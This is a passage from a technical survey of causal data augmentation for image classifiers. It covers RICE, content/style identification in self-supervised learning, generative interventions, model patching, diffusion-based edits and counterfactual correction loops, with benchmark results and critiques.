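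On Colored MNIST, all ten candidates scored between 50.0% and 50.4%, where chance is 50%. Even the best possible domain classifier would be right only 52.5% of the time, because colour matches the digit's correct class in 70% of the images in one training domain and 65% in the other. Translation had the lowest score, although moving a digit doesn't change its colour. Hue was second lowest, 0.0002 percentage points higher, and rotation narrowly missed selection.

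On PACS, all ten scores were between 96.0% and 97.0%. Brightness was selected with 96.46%, while rotation, which drastically reduces accuracy on this dataset, was not selected with 96.59%. The selected colour changes left the domain almost perfectly recognisable, so they can't have cut the arrow from domain to features. They still improved accuracy on sketches from 54.1% to 72.2%, which accounts for more than half of the total gain. A plausible reason is that sketches are black and white, so a classifier that relies on colour fails on them.

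To know whether an augmentation removed the right arrow, one needs either prior knowledge of which factors it changes or test data in which the spurious correlation is absent. Label accuracy in the training domains is not enough. On Colored MNIST, the selected augmentations reduced it from 87.4% to 72.1% because they removed a clue that predicted the label in training, and someone who saw only this drop might have rejected them. The algorithm seems most useful for choosing among augmentations that one already believes leave the causal factor unchanged.

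### Causal invariant transformations

Such prior knowledge can be enough without any domain labels. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*, assume that the label arises as

Y := m(r(X), η)

Here r(X) is the causal feature of the image, such as the outline of a cow, and η is noise that is independent of r(X) and has a fixed distribution. The label comes after the image in this model, as when an annotator assigns it. The rest of the image can be correlated with both r(X) and η, and these correlations can change between domains.

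A causal invariant transformation is any T that leaves the causal feature r unchanged, so r(T(x)) = r(x) for every image x. We can often recognise such a transformation without knowing a formula for r. For example, we know that replacing the grass with sand doesn't change a cow's outline, even though we can't write down the function that computes the outline from the pixels.

Nobody can list all the transformations that leave the causal feature unchanged, but the main theorem requires only a subset, called a causal essential set. A subset is causal essential if, for any two images with the same causal feature, some finite chain of its transformations turns the first image into the second. If the invariant transformations are the rotations by whole degrees, the rotation by 1° is an essential set by itself, because repeating it gives all the others.

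According to the theorem, one should minimise the ordinary training loss among models whose output doesn't change under any transformation in the essential set. The proof has three steps:

1. If the output stays the same under each transformation, it stays the same under any chain of them. By the definition of an essential set, the model gives the same output for any two images with the same causal feature. Its output is therefore a function of r(X) alone.
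2. Among functions of r(X), the one with the lowest training loss is the best prediction of Y from the causal feature. This prediction is the same in every domain, since m and the distribution of η don't change.
3. For any rival model, there is a domain in which η is independent of the whole image. Nothing except r(X) helps to predict Y there, so the rival can't do better. The invariant model therefore has the smallest possible worst-case loss over all domains that obey the equation.

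Unlimited data from a single domain are enough for this. The assumption that η is independent of r(X) excludes cases where a hidden confounder acts through the causal feature. Akbar and colleagues showed that a valid augmentation can't remove the bias in those cases.

The definition of an essential set is also demanding. Swapping red and green turns a red 7 into the same 7 in green, but never into a 7 with a different slant. If r(X) is the digit's identity, colour swaps are not an essential set, and a model invariant to them may still use the writer's slant. For photographs, an essential set would have to connect every picture of a cow to every other picture with the same outline.

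#### Adding invariance to training

Exact invariance is hard to impose on a neural network, so Wang and colleagues add a penalty to the loss. Their algorithm, RICE, minimises

average of L(h(x), y) + λ × average of max_T D(h(x), h(T(x)))

L is the ordinary loss, h is the model, D measures how far apart two outputs are, and the maximum is over the available transformations. Ordinary augmentation only adds T(x) to the training set with the same label. RICE also uses the fact that x and T(x) are versions of one image.

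In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, the model had to predict the area of a triangle, up to a constant factor, plus noise that was correlated with the triangle's direction. They used five transformations that preserve area, such as a rotation by 15° and a reflection. Ordinary training was best when the test data had the same correlation as the training data, and worst when the correlation was reversed. RICE had the best worst-case error, close to the variance of the noise. The five transformations are not strictly an essential set, since finite chains of them reach only countably many triangles. They probably sufficed because the model was simple.

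The second experiment used digits whose ink and background colours depended on the digit in training but were random in testing. The transformation replaced each coloured image with the original white-on-black MNIST image, which amounts to setting the colours to constants. RICE reached 96.9% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for ordinary training on the same coloured and uncoloured images and 28.1% for the best of five other methods. A classifier trained on both kinds of image can apparently learn to use colour in the coloured images and shape in the others. The comparison favours RICE, because only RICE used the information about which two images belonged together, but it shows how much that information improves accuracy.

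On PACS, Wang and colleagues used CycleGAN to translate images between the styles of the training domains. With a deeper network than Ilse and colleagues had used, average accuracy was 85.5% with ordinary training and 88.4% with RICE. Ordinary training with the translated images added gave about 85.7%, so almost all of the gain came from comparing each image with its translations. CycleGAN changed more than style, for example by putting grass behind a cartoon dog, so the translations were not exact invariant transformations. On VLCS, a collection of photographs from four sources, RICE raised accuracy less, from 77.5% to 79.3%.

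*GRIT* (2025) examines when an incomplete or imperfect collection of such pairs is useful. Many pairs may repeat one kind of change and leave out others, so it helps to combine different kinds. On UrbanCars, an image dataset with two spurious features, the background and an accompanying object, robustness to both improved when the training pairs included changes to each. Individual pairs can also contain unwanted differences, as long as the harmful variation stands out across the collection.

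Methods that rely on domain labels rather than a known intervention need varied domains. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026) compares the two approaches in a model that generates sound and video, where colour was spuriously correlated with events. Three methods based on finding stable patterns across two training domains had an error of about 0.08 on new data, hardly better than ordinary training. Training with a known intervention on colour had an error of 0.001 without any domain labels. According to the paper, the other methods could work with enough different domains, and only someone who can construct the intervention can use it.

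### Separating content from style without labels

Much self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled images, also uses pairs of images. The network, called an encoder, turns each image into a list of numbers called its representation. Contrastive learning trains the encoder to produce similar representations for two augmented versions of the same image and dissimilar ones for different images. A simple classifier can later use these representations for a specific task.

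von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, ask what such a representation contains. They divide the factors behind an image into content C, which the augmentation never changes, and style S, which it may change:

C := f_C(U_C)

S := f_S(C, U_S)

X := f(C, S)

U_C and U_S are independent noise terms. An arrow from content to style is allowed, as when hares have fur that matches their surroundings. An arrow from style to content is not allowed, because changing the style would then also change the content.

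Augmentation replaces the second line with S := f̃_S(C, U_S, U_A), where U_A is the randomness of the augmentation. It keeps the noise terms of the original image, so the augmented image is a counterfactual that shows how the same scene would have looked with a different style. The intervention is soft because the new style can still depend on the content.

#### The identification theorem

Let φ be the encoder and x̃ the augmented version of x. The most general of the paper's three theorems concerns encoders that minimise

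E‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖² − H(φ(x))

The first term makes the two representations agree. The second rewards entropy, which pushes the representations to spread out as evenly as possible and prevents the encoder from giving every image the same output. Contrastive learning approximates this objective when there are very many images to compare.

The theorem says that such an encoder recovers the content up to an invertible function, so φ(x) contains all the information in C and no other information. It requires that

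- f is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so the image determines all the factors;
- the factors are continuous, and their joint density is smooth and positive almost everywhere;
- every style variable has some chance of changing, and when it changes, it can take any value in some neighbourhood of its old one;
- the representation has as many dimensions as the content.

To prove it, von Kügelgen and colleagues construct an encoder that ignores style and spreads the content uniformly over a cube. This encoder minimizes both terms, so any other optimal encoder must too. If an encoder's output depended on style anywhere, a small change of style there would make the two representations differ, and the first term would not be zero. The output is therefore a function of content alone, and that function must be invertible because it turns the smooth distribution of the content into a uniform one with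 the same number of dimensions.

The encoder learns to ignore style by comparing two versions of each image, as in RICE, so the augmentation doesn't have to make content and style independent, unlike interventions that remove confounding from a dataset. If the hues in the data cover the whole range, even a slight hue jitter is enough in theory, since an encoder that ignores every small change of hue also ignores large ones. The red and green digits don't meet this condition. A jitter of less than 60° leaves gaps between the two groups of hues, so an encoder could ignore every change within a group and still tell the groups apart.

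Content can also include factors other than the causal one. If the only augmentation is hue rotation, slant and line thickness are content because hue rotation doesn't change them. A classifier that uses the representation may still rely on the writer's slant. Von Kügelgen and colleagues write that the choice of augmentation implicitly defines what is content and what is style, and they advise particular care in areas such as medical imaging.

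#### Re-rendered scenes and edited images

In simulations with five content and five style variables, the representation explained at least 98% of the variation in content. It explained at most 7% of the variation in style when all the variables were independent, 37% when variables were correlated within each block but not between content and style, and 80% when content also influenced style. Some information about style therefore remained even when content and style were uncorrelated. The theorem rules this out only for a perfectly trained encoder with unlimited data. A high score is unsurprising when content influences style, because a representation of digits that contained only shape would also predict the ink colour 95% of the time.

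The second experiment used computer-rendered images of seven kinds of objects with known positions, rotations and colours, so the researchers could make the second image of each pair in two ways. They either changed the factors and rendered the scene again, or applied a standard augmentation to the finished image. The table gives the scores for predicting the kind of object from the representation; guessing would score 0.14.

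| What changes | Scene rendered again | Finished image edited |
|---|---|---|
| Hues | 1.00 | 0.42 (colour distortion) |
| Positions | 1.00 | 0.28 (large crops), 0.14 (small crops) |
| Rotations | 1.00 | 0.33 (image rotation) |
| Rotations and hues | 1.00 | 0.59 (image rotation and colour distortion) |
| Positions and hues | 1.00 | 0.97 (large crops and colour distortion), 1.00 (small crops and colour distortion) |

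This is close to a direct test of intervention-augmentation equivariance, and most standard augmentations failed it. Rotating an image also moves the object across the picture. Colour distortion produces colour combinations that the renderer never would. With small crops alone, the representation captured the background's hue perfectly but contained nothing about the kind of object, although both were unchanged and should have counted as content. The encoder had apparently used hue as a shortcut for matching the two crops. Adding colour distortion removed this shortcut, which may explain why practitioners combine the two.

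#### The contrast with ReLIC

*Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues, 2020) had already described augmentations as interventions on style. Its method, ReLIC, assumes that content and style are independent, so there is no arrow between them. It treats each augmentation, *a*, as a hard intervention that sets style to a value *s_a*. This fits greyscale conversion, which sets every image's saturation to zero, but not a 30° hue shift, which leaves red and green digits with different hues.

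ReLIC gives every training image its own label, and the network has to recognise an augmented image among the others. Mitrovic and colleagues require the predicted probabilities to be the same under every augmentation, so they extend the usual contrastive loss with a penalty for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predictions under different augmentations.

Recognising individual images is the most fine-grained version of any classification task. If the probability of each image is the same under two augmentations, so is the probability of "dog", which is a sum over all the images of dogs. Mitrovic and colleagues use this sum to prove that invariance on the fine-grained task carries over to every coarser one. On corrupted photographs from ImageNet, ReLIC's error was 4.9 percentage points lower than a label-trained network's. A later paper, *Pushing the limits of self-supervised ResNets*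 (2022), starts from the same two losses.

Mitrovic and colleagues argue that the contrastive loss alone doesn't guarantee generalisation, while von Kügelgen and colleagues show that a similar objective isolates the content without an extra penalty. Both can be right, because the second result describes a perfect optimum with unlimited data. At that optimum, the two versions of an image have identical representations, so ReLIC's penalty would be zero. The penalty can make a difference only when training is imperfect, as it is in practice. ReLIC's theorem doesn't show that the representation recovers the content.

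#### Separating individual factors

Recovering the content as a block still leaves its factors mixed. An encoder that outputs an object's horizontal and vertical positions provides the same information as one that outputs their sum and difference. *Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) shows that a suitable augmentation can distinguish the two encoders.

In this method, the augmentation also changes the content factors, but keeps their average for each image the same. Each image i gets its own recorded augmentation strengths s_i, which determine how much each factor j varies:

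log Var(factor j | image i) = b_0j + b_j · s_i

The vector b_j is the factor's "fingerprint". If the horizontal and vertical positions vary independently, with variances v1 and v2, then their sum and difference, each divided by √2, have covariance (v1 − v2)/2. When the variances are always equal, the sum and difference are uncorrelated and cannot be distinguished from the original positions. When v1 = e^s and v2 = e^(2s), the sum and difference are correlated for every image with s ≠ 0. Smith proves that in a model with Gaussian factors, the individual factors can be identified up to order, scale and shift if their fingerprints differ.

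The experiments used simple shapes with three target factors: horizontal position, vertical position and size. When the augmentation strength was the same for every image, the average correlation between the learned numbers and their matching factors was 0.84. It rose to 0.93 when the strengths varied moderately but fell to 0.58 when they varied most, possibly because the shifts had become too large. The augmentations targeted factors that Smith already knew, and none of the experiments used natural photographs.

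## Changing non-causal factors with generative models

In von Kügelgen and colleagues' experiment, re-rendering a scene with new hues or positions worked far better than most edits of the finished image. But nobody can re-render a photograph, and no simple pixel operation moves the camera, changes the time of day or puts a cow on a beach. Generative models can approximate such changes because they have learned from many photographs what the results look like, although they have also learned which backgrounds usually appear with which objects.

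### Why sampling from a generator isn't enough

Suppose a generator is trained on the 1,000 red and green digits and used to generate 500 new 7s. A good generator will make about 475 of them green, as in the data. Adding equal numbers of new 1s and 7s, however many, leaves the training set's 95% colour match and 0.714 bits of mutual information unchanged.

This dependence is easy to overlook in a conditional generator, which receives the class as an input. BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, computes an image as

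x := G(h0, y)

Here y is the class and h0 is random noise independent of the class. The background still depends on the class, because the network turns the noise into a background typical of that class. Removing this dependence requires a separate intervention on the background.

In *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020) compared sampling from a generator with intervening on it. They trained a small generator on handwritten digits whose background colours depended on the digit in the training data, then trained classifiers on its output, with and without random changes to the generator's internal code.

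| Training images | Accuracy with the training colours | Accuracy without the colour link |
|---|---|---|
| Original digits | 99.5% | 8.3% |
| Samples from the generator | 59.9% | 11.3% |
| Generated images with interventions | 58.5% | 29.6% |

Random guessing would score 10%, so plain sampling did little better than chance once the colour link was gone. The interventions helped, but the classifier trained with them still lost half its accuracy. This suggests that it still relied on colour, because a classifier that ignored colour would score about the same in both columns.

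### Generative interventions step by step

For photographs, Mao and colleagues use this graph:

C → Z → X → Y

C → Y

F → X

F is the causal factor, Z stands for non-causal factors such as background and viewpoint, and C is a hidden confounder. For example, photographs of ladles often include a hand, a non-causal factor that helps a classifier predict "ladle". The label comes after the image, as it does when an annotator looks at a picture and labels it.

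To measure this link in ImageNet, they needed values for Z, which nobody had recorded. They obtained estimates in three steps:

1. BigGAN generated ten typical images per class, and the researchers altered each one by random amounts along 55 directions in the generator's internal code.
2. A network learned to estimate these amounts from the altered images. Its average error on held-out images was 0.36, compared with about 5.6 for guessing.
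3. The network estimated the same quantities for real ImageNet photographs, and a classifier tried to predict the class from these estimates alone.

The classifier's accuracy was up to eight times chance, though with 1,000 classes that would be only 0.8%. Mao and colleagues consider the figure a lower bound because BigGAN captures only some non-causal factors. It could also be too high, because the estimating network had trained only on generated images, so its errors on real photographs may depend on the object and reveal the class.

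The intervention itself uses the same kind of directions. An earlier method, GANSpace, finds the main directions in which BigGAN's intermediate features vary. Moving along one of them produces a similar visual change in every class, such as a new viewpoint or a whiter background. For a direction r, the new features are

h* := h + σs′r − μ

where s′ is a random step, σ scales it and μ is an offset. The step comes from the same uniform distribution for every class. A regression then finds input noise that would give these features, and BigGAN generates the new image with the class unchanged.

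Mao and colleagues draw this as deleting the arrow from C to the steered factors. Strictly speaking, the intervention is soft. The new value is the old one plus a random step, so it can still carry information about the class, as it can when hue is shifted over only part of the colour wheel.

The classifier φ trains on three kinds of images:

loss = L(φ(X), Y) + λ1 L(φ(X_int), Y′) + λ2 L(φ(X_itr), Y″)

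X contains the original photographs and X_int contains the steered BigGAN images. X_itr contains original photographs restyled to match steered images using neural style transfer, which changes textures and backgrounds but mostly not the viewpoint. Mao and colleagues first tried to find a code in BigGAN for each photograph, but the codes didn't reproduce the photographs well enough.

In the main experiments without style transfer, λ1 was 0.05 for a small network (ResNet-18) and 0.2 for a larger one (ResNet-152). The original photographs therefore had 20 and 5 times the weight of the generated ones, respectively, and most of their spurious correlations remained in the training data.

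#### Results on ObjectNet and ImageNet-C

ObjectNet is a set of test photographs that breaks the usual links between objects and their backgrounds, contexts and viewpoints. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, to ImageNet pictures. Error on it is scaled so that AlexNet, an older network, scores 100.

| Training images | ObjectNet accuracy, ResNet-18 | ObjectNet accuracy, ResNet-152 | ImageNet-C error, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-C error, ResNet-152 |
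|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 20.5% | 30.0% | 87.2 | 69.3 |
| With plain BigGAN samples | 20.6% | 33.2% | 86.5 | 69.0 |
| With steered BigGAN images | 22.1% | 34.5% | 74.7 | 61.7 |

Compared with plain samples, the most informative baseline, steering added 1.4 points on ObjectNet for the small network and 1.3 for the large one. The larger gain over "ImageNet only" for ResNet-152 partly reflects extra training, because only the augmented versions were fine-tuned for another 40 epochs.

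The best ObjectNet accuracy was 39.4%, a record at the time and 9.4 points above the published benchmark. But adding ordinary rotation and colour jitter had already raised accuracy to 37.4%. The gains were much larger on ImageNet-C, which tests corruptions such as noise and pixelation that have little to do with backgrounds or viewpoints. Greater variety in the training images may explain those gains better than the removal of a confounder.

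### A bound that is too wide to help

If steering reaches only some of the confounded factors, the data don't determine P(y | do(x)). Mao and colleagues therefore use a bound from Pearl. With c running over the states of the confounder,

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_c P(y | x, c) P(c)

One can split P(c) into P(c, x), the part in which c occurs together with the image x, and the remainder. The first part contributes P(x, y) to the sum. In the remainder, P(y | x, c) is unknown but lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1 − P(x). This gives

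P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x)

For data generated under an intervention z, the corresponding interval has width 1 − P(x | z). Mao and colleagues conclude that the best intervention maximizes P(x | z).

But P(x | z) is the probability of one exact image. If all black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 10^−30. The probability of a photograph is typically far smaller, so the interval is practically [0, 1] with or without the intervention. The intervals of two classes could avoid overlapping only if P(x | z) exceeded 1/2, which would mean that a single image made up more than half of the data.

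The experiments measure how similar generated images are to held-out ImageNet photographs, using the features of a trained network. The calculation gives every generated image a probability of 1, so the result isn't a probability. Even if one reads the best reported value, −5.162, as a log probability, P(x | z) would be about 0.006 and the interval would still be 0.994 wide.

Classifier accuracy did rise with this similarity score as the interventions became stronger. This would be expected even without the bound, because training images are more useful when they resemble the test images. Besides intervening more strongly, the strong version also had more varied images, because it started from 1,000 noise vectors per class instead of the weak version's 50.

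The paper's appendix adds a linear case in which the randomised factor Z serves as an instrumental variable. The effect of X on Y is then the covariance of Z and Y divided by the covariance of Z and X. Augmentation can't use this formula because the label stays the same while Z changes, which makes the numerator zero. Akbar and colleagues call their transformations only "IV-like" for the same reason.

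### Translating between subgroups of one class

Steering needs a direction that has the same meaning in every class. *Model Patching* (Goel, Gu and colleagues, 2020) instead learns a separate change for each class by training a CycleGAN to translate between that class's subgroups. In one example, a set of skin photographs, harmless lesions often appear next to coloured bandages, so a classifier may take a bandage as a sign that a lesion is harmless. The CycleGAN for the harmless class translates between lesions with and without a bandage.

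Both sets of images have the same label, so training does not encourage the CycleGAN to change the class. The CycleGAN in Reddy and colleagues' comparison lacks this safeguard. A CycleGAN trained on all red and all green digits could learn that green digits are usually 7s and turn a red 1 into a green 7, whereas training only on 7s would not encourage it to produce a 1.

Every training image gets a version for each subgroup of its class. For the digits, each 7 would have a red and a green version, so colour would no longer predict the digit among these versions. The training loss then has two parts:

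- A robustness term takes the subgroup with the highest loss in each class and averages over the classes.
- A consistency term penalises differences between the predictions for an image's versions. It also compares the prediction for the original image with their average, so that the classifier learns to ignore flaws the CycleGAN introduces.

Goel and colleagues justify the consistency term using a coupled set, which contains an example and its hypothetical counterparts in the other subgroups. They prove that the information a prediction carries about the subgroup, given the coupled set, is at most a combination of the consistency loss and the CycleGAN's loss. If both losses were zero, the prediction would carry no further information about the subgroup. The guarantee weakens as the CycleGAN's loss grows.

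On the skin photographs, the method raised accuracy for the worst subgroup by 11.7 points over a baseline that used subgroup labels without generated images. On the other benchmarks, replacing the CycleGAN with standard augmentations widened the gap between the best and worst subgroups by 3.35 points, so the learned translation helped beyond the effect of the new loss. Combining the CycleGAN with standard augmentations added another 1.5 points to worst-subgroup accuracy.

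The method needs subgroup labels and enough examples in each subgroup, which are often missing where the spurious correlation is strongest.

### Describing the intervention in words

A text-to-image model can make changes for which the training set has no examples. In *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2022) used Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that follows written prompts. Their main editing method, SDEdit, adds noise to a photograph and then removes it while following a prompt such as "a sketch of an elephant". This can change the style or surroundings while keeping much of the original layout.

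They trained classifiers on edited images and images from one domain of a dataset, such as the photographs in PACS, then tested them on the other domains. Across four datasets, edits made with the shortest prompts made a ResNet-50 classifier about 5 points more accurate than PixMix did. PixMix was the strongest of ten older augmentation methods, but it had beaten ordinary training by only 1.1 points. On DomainNet, the largest of the four datasets, the edits improved accuracy by 5.5 points, while traditional augmentation barely helped.

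The choice of editing method mattered most, followed by the wording of the prompts. Filtering out unsuitable images afterwards didn't consistently help.

These comparisons favour the generator in two ways. The prompts name the test domain, so the classifier trains on generated sketches before it is tested on real ones. Stable Diffusion was also trained on a huge collection of web images that the other methods didn't use. In several cases, retrieving suitable images from that collection worked about as well as generating them. Some of the benefit therefore comes from additional data, although the experiments show that a short prompt is enough to turn that data into useful variation.

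### When nobody has labelled the spurious factor

Prompts and subgroup labels both require someone to know the spurious factor. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, try to do without this knowledge:

1. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, turns each training image into a list of numbers. A clustering algorithm groups similar images within each class.
2. Each cluster gets its own new word, and Stable Diffusion learns to associate that word with the images in the cluster.
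3. The generator produces as many images as the original dataset contains, with rare clusters appearing most often. The classifier trains on both sets.
4. The generator also produces a small set with equal numbers from each group of similar clusters. The researchers use it to retrain only the classifier's last layer.

Waterbirds, a benchmark of waterbirds and landbirds on water and land backgrounds, illustrates the third step. The background matches the bird in 95% of its 4,795 training images, and only 56 images show waterbirds on land. If the clusters coincided exactly with the four combinations of bird and background, SAGE's sampling rule would give about 95% of the generated images a mismatched background. In the pooled data, about 74% of each kind of bird would be on land, so the background would no longer predict the bird.

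The real clusters are smaller and more mixed. On average, 93.7% of the images in a Waterbirds cluster share a background, but putting each class in a single cluster would give 86%. The evidence is stronger for CelebA, where 98.2% of the images in a cluster share a gender, compared with 58% for one cluster per class. For MetaShift, a set of images of cats and dogs with different objects in the background, the figure is only 72.5%.

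The table gives accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land. The fourth row uses the best of three sizes for the balanced set.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| With plain Stable Diffusion images | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| With SAGE images | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| Original images, last layer retrained on SAGE's balanced set | 88.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
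| Full method | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

Plain samples lowered worst-group accuracy on two of the three datasets, which confirms that sampling alone isn't an intervention. SAGE's targeted images helped, but most of the improvement on Waterbirds and CelebA came from retraining the last layer on a balanced set.

The full method beat earlier methods that used no group labels by 0.8 points on Waterbirds, 7.7 on CelebA and 5.6 on MetaShift. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy varied from 84.1% to 88.6% depending on the size of the balanced set, and the best size is hard to choose without group labels.

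### Correcting a trained classifier

Another way to find the spurious factor is to look for edits that change a trained classifier's answer. Counterfactual knowledge distillation does this in a loop:

1. Edit a training image so that the classifier predicts a different class.
2. Ask a teacher, who may be a person or another model, whether the edit changed the causal factor.
3. If it did, discard the image. If only a non-causal factor changed, add the image to the training set with its original label.
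4. Retrain the classifier.

If a classifier answers "blond" after an edit that changes only the gender of a person who isn't blond, the edited picture goes into the training set with the label "not blond". Each such image weakens the correlation between gender and hair color that the classifier was using. In Akbar and colleagues' linear analysis, augmentation reduced the bias only if it changed the mistaken part of the prediction, and this procedure selects images with that property.

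Older editing methods needed many gradient calculations per image. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, replace these with a single step. A pretrained network such as CLIP turns the image into a vector z, and a dictionary provides directions v_k that ideally correspond to separate properties. Changing property k from c_k to c′_k gives

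z′ := z + (c′_k − c_k) v_k

The new value is the highest or lowest value found in a validation set, so this property stays within its observed range. A diffusion decoder then turns z′ into an image, using a second code from the original image to preserve pose, layout and texture.

In the table, "gain" is the share of the remaining error that the correction removes, calculated from accuracy averaged over all combinations of class and spurious factor. SCE is the strongest of the gradient-based methods tested.

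| Task | Spurious factor | Gain, new method | Gain, SCE | Edits per second, new method | Edits per second, SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 77.0% | 90.6% | 47.8 | 0.02 |
| Blond hair (CelebA) | Gender | 35.5% | 23.4% | 14.3 | 0.02 |
| Tumour in tissue (Camelyon17) | Hospital | 35.0% | 22.2% | 0.35 | 0.02 |

The speed advantage is clear, but the evidence on accuracy is mixed. SCE was better on the squares but was run only once on each of the other two tasks, and the new method's results for tumours varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 10 points). An earlier version of the work, *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026), reported a gain of 20.4% on CelebA, below SCE's 23.4%. The later version recovers the original image more accurately and uses a different rule for the size of each edit.

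Most of these experiments used a teacher that had trained on data without the spurious correlation. Anyone who had such a classifier could use it directly, so the results show what the loop can do with near-ideal feedback. An easier option is for a person to judge each direction once, from a collage of examples. This worked just as well for the squares (a gain of 80.1%) but reduced the gain on CelebA from 32.7% to 20.9% in the same run, because the directions there mix several properties.

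Bender and colleagues also tried deleting the spurious direction from CLIP's representation instead of adding edited images. For a simple classifier trained on that representation, the gain on CelebA was 22.6%, compared with 70.6% for the edited images. They attribute the difference to the representation encoding gender in several directions, so deleting one leaves some of that information. An edited image can change all of these directions together.

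### Altered objects and missed factors

All these methods assume that the edit leaves the causal factor unchanged. Bender and colleagues found edits that clearly violated this assumption when they examined a classifier that distinguished freight cars from passenger cars. Their method revealed that the classifier relied on rail tracks, but many of the edits rebuilt the whole scene, and some left no railway car at all. An empty track labelled "passenger car" would teach the classifier a false association, so the teacher's check is essential here. Edits can also exaggerate properties they were supposed to preserve, which is called attribute amplification.

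Small generator flaws matter most when classes differ in small details. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) compares generated images with real ones retrieved for the same task. It also tests the effect of generator flaws by adding them to the real images in increasing amounts. When the classes were aircraft models, any amount lowered accuracy. For ImageNet's broader classes, accuracy barely fell until the flaws were fairly strong.

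But even heavily flawed aircraft photographs were better training data than fully generated ones. Up to a point, the flawed photographs still showed the right engines in the right places, which suggests that wrong details in the generated aircraft did more harm than visible flaws. In causal terms, the generator had changed Z0 but kept the old label.

The opposite failure is to leave a spurious factor unchanged. GANSpace directions cover only variation that BigGAN has learned, prompts cover only factors that someone has thought of, and SAGE's clusters reflect the differences that are most prominent in CLIP's features. If photographs of ladles also tend to come from one type of camera, randomising the kitchen background leaves that link in place.

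### Generator artefacts as new shortcuts

A classifier that recognises the generator's flaws can predict the label from the spurious factor and whether the image is original or generated, as with the balanced pool of original and generated digits. In the idealised Waterbirds calculation, this rule would be right about 95% of the time in training but still fail on real waterbirds on land.

This could be one reason SAGE's mixed training set helped less than retraining the last layer on generated images alone, where origin can't be a clue because every image is generated. Luo and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

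*From Fake to Real* (2023) identifies the same danger in mixing real and synthetic images, and proposes training the classifier first on balanced synthetic images and then on real ones. Neither stage contains both kinds, so telling them apart doesn't help the classifier during training. The real images are still biased, so the method depends on the classifier retaining what it learned in the first stage.

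Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, keep the mixture and tell the classifier where not to look. They compare each photograph with its edited version and mark the pixels that changed substantially. During training, a penalty applies whenever small changes to those pixels would affect the score for the correct class:

penalty = ‖(1 − M) ⊙ ∇f_y(x̃)‖²

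The mask M is 1 for unchanged pixels and 0 for edited ones, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The gradient ∇f_y(x̃) measures how strongly the correct class's score depends on each pixel of the edited image x̃.

Ordinary training reached 62.2% accuracy on Waterbirds, and adding photographs whose backgrounds a diffusion model had edited raised this to 71.4%. With the penalty, accuracy averaged 80.7%. The gain was under one point on a dataset of 200 bird species and on photographs from wildlife cameras. Accuracy fell by less than a point when the masks marked an object area up to 30% too large or too small.

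The Waterbirds result shows that a classifier can still depend on the edited region after training on varied backgrounds. It doesn't show how much of that dependence came from artefacts, because the penalty covers the new background and the generator's flaws together.

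## Intervening on the causal factor or on all factors

Steering, image translation and text prompts usually change the background or another non-causal factor and keep the label. A generator can also change the object itself and give the image a new label. This is do(Z0), the intervention Reddy and colleagues favour. Sauer and Geiger change shape, texture and background together.

### The do(Z0) algorithm

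For the red and green digits, the procedure is:

1. Draw a new digit z0′ from the overall distribution of digits, ignoring the writer and the pen.
2. Generate an image of that digit, with the other factors distributed as they are in the whole population.
3. Label the image z0′ and add it to the training set.

The second step is the difficult one. The image should come from

p(x | do(z0′)) = Σ_u p(x | z0′, u) p(u)

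but a generator that learns from the confounded data, with the digit as its only input, produces

p(x | z0′) = Σ_u p(x | z0′, u) p(u | z0′)

For a 7, the first formula gives green ink half the time and the second gives it 95% of the time, so plain sampling preserves the correlation.

One solution is to train the generator only on images in which digit and colour are unrelated, as Reddy and colleagues did in 2023. Another is to pick an existing image at random and replace its digit while keeping everything else. Reddy and colleagues did this in their 2022 paper with a CycleGAN and two extra networks. One network penalised the generator for failing to change the factor it was supposed to change, and the other for changing the factor it was supposed to keep.

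The two solutions differ when there are several non-causal factors. If red ink usually appears on yellow paper, replacing only the digit preserves that correlation, as do(Z0) requires. A generator trained only on uncorrelated images removes the correlation, so its output is closer to do(Z0, Z_cnf). The difference matters little for a digit classifier, because neither ink color nor paper color predicts the new digit.

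Label-preserving edits change the colour instead of the digit. Recolouring a green 7 gives a red 7 with the label 7, while replacing its digit gives a green 1 with the label 1. Both combinations are rare in the original data, so adding them weakens the correlation between colour and label, but the methods fail in different ways. If recolouring damages the digit, the old label may be wrong. If digit replacement leaves the 7 looking like a 7, the new label is wrong. If the generator changes the colour along with the digit, the label is correct but the correlation remains.

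Bender and colleagues' correction loop discards edited images whose causal feature has changed. Some of these are the images do(Z0) needs, provided they are relabeled and nothing else in them has changed. Changing only the causal feature is also difficult in text. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) warns that rewriting a causal attribute of an answer can also inadvertently change spurious ones.

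*Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021) combines both kinds of edit. Some of its images show the original object on a new background and keep the original label. Others show the background with the object removed, and the classifier learns, for example, to give every class the same probability for these images. Removing the object sets the causal factor to a value outside the list of classes, so no ordinary label fits.

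### When the causal factor produces other factors

Intervening on digit shape alone is enough when shape and the other factors are related only through the confounders U, because a shape drawn independently of U is independent of everything else that U affects.

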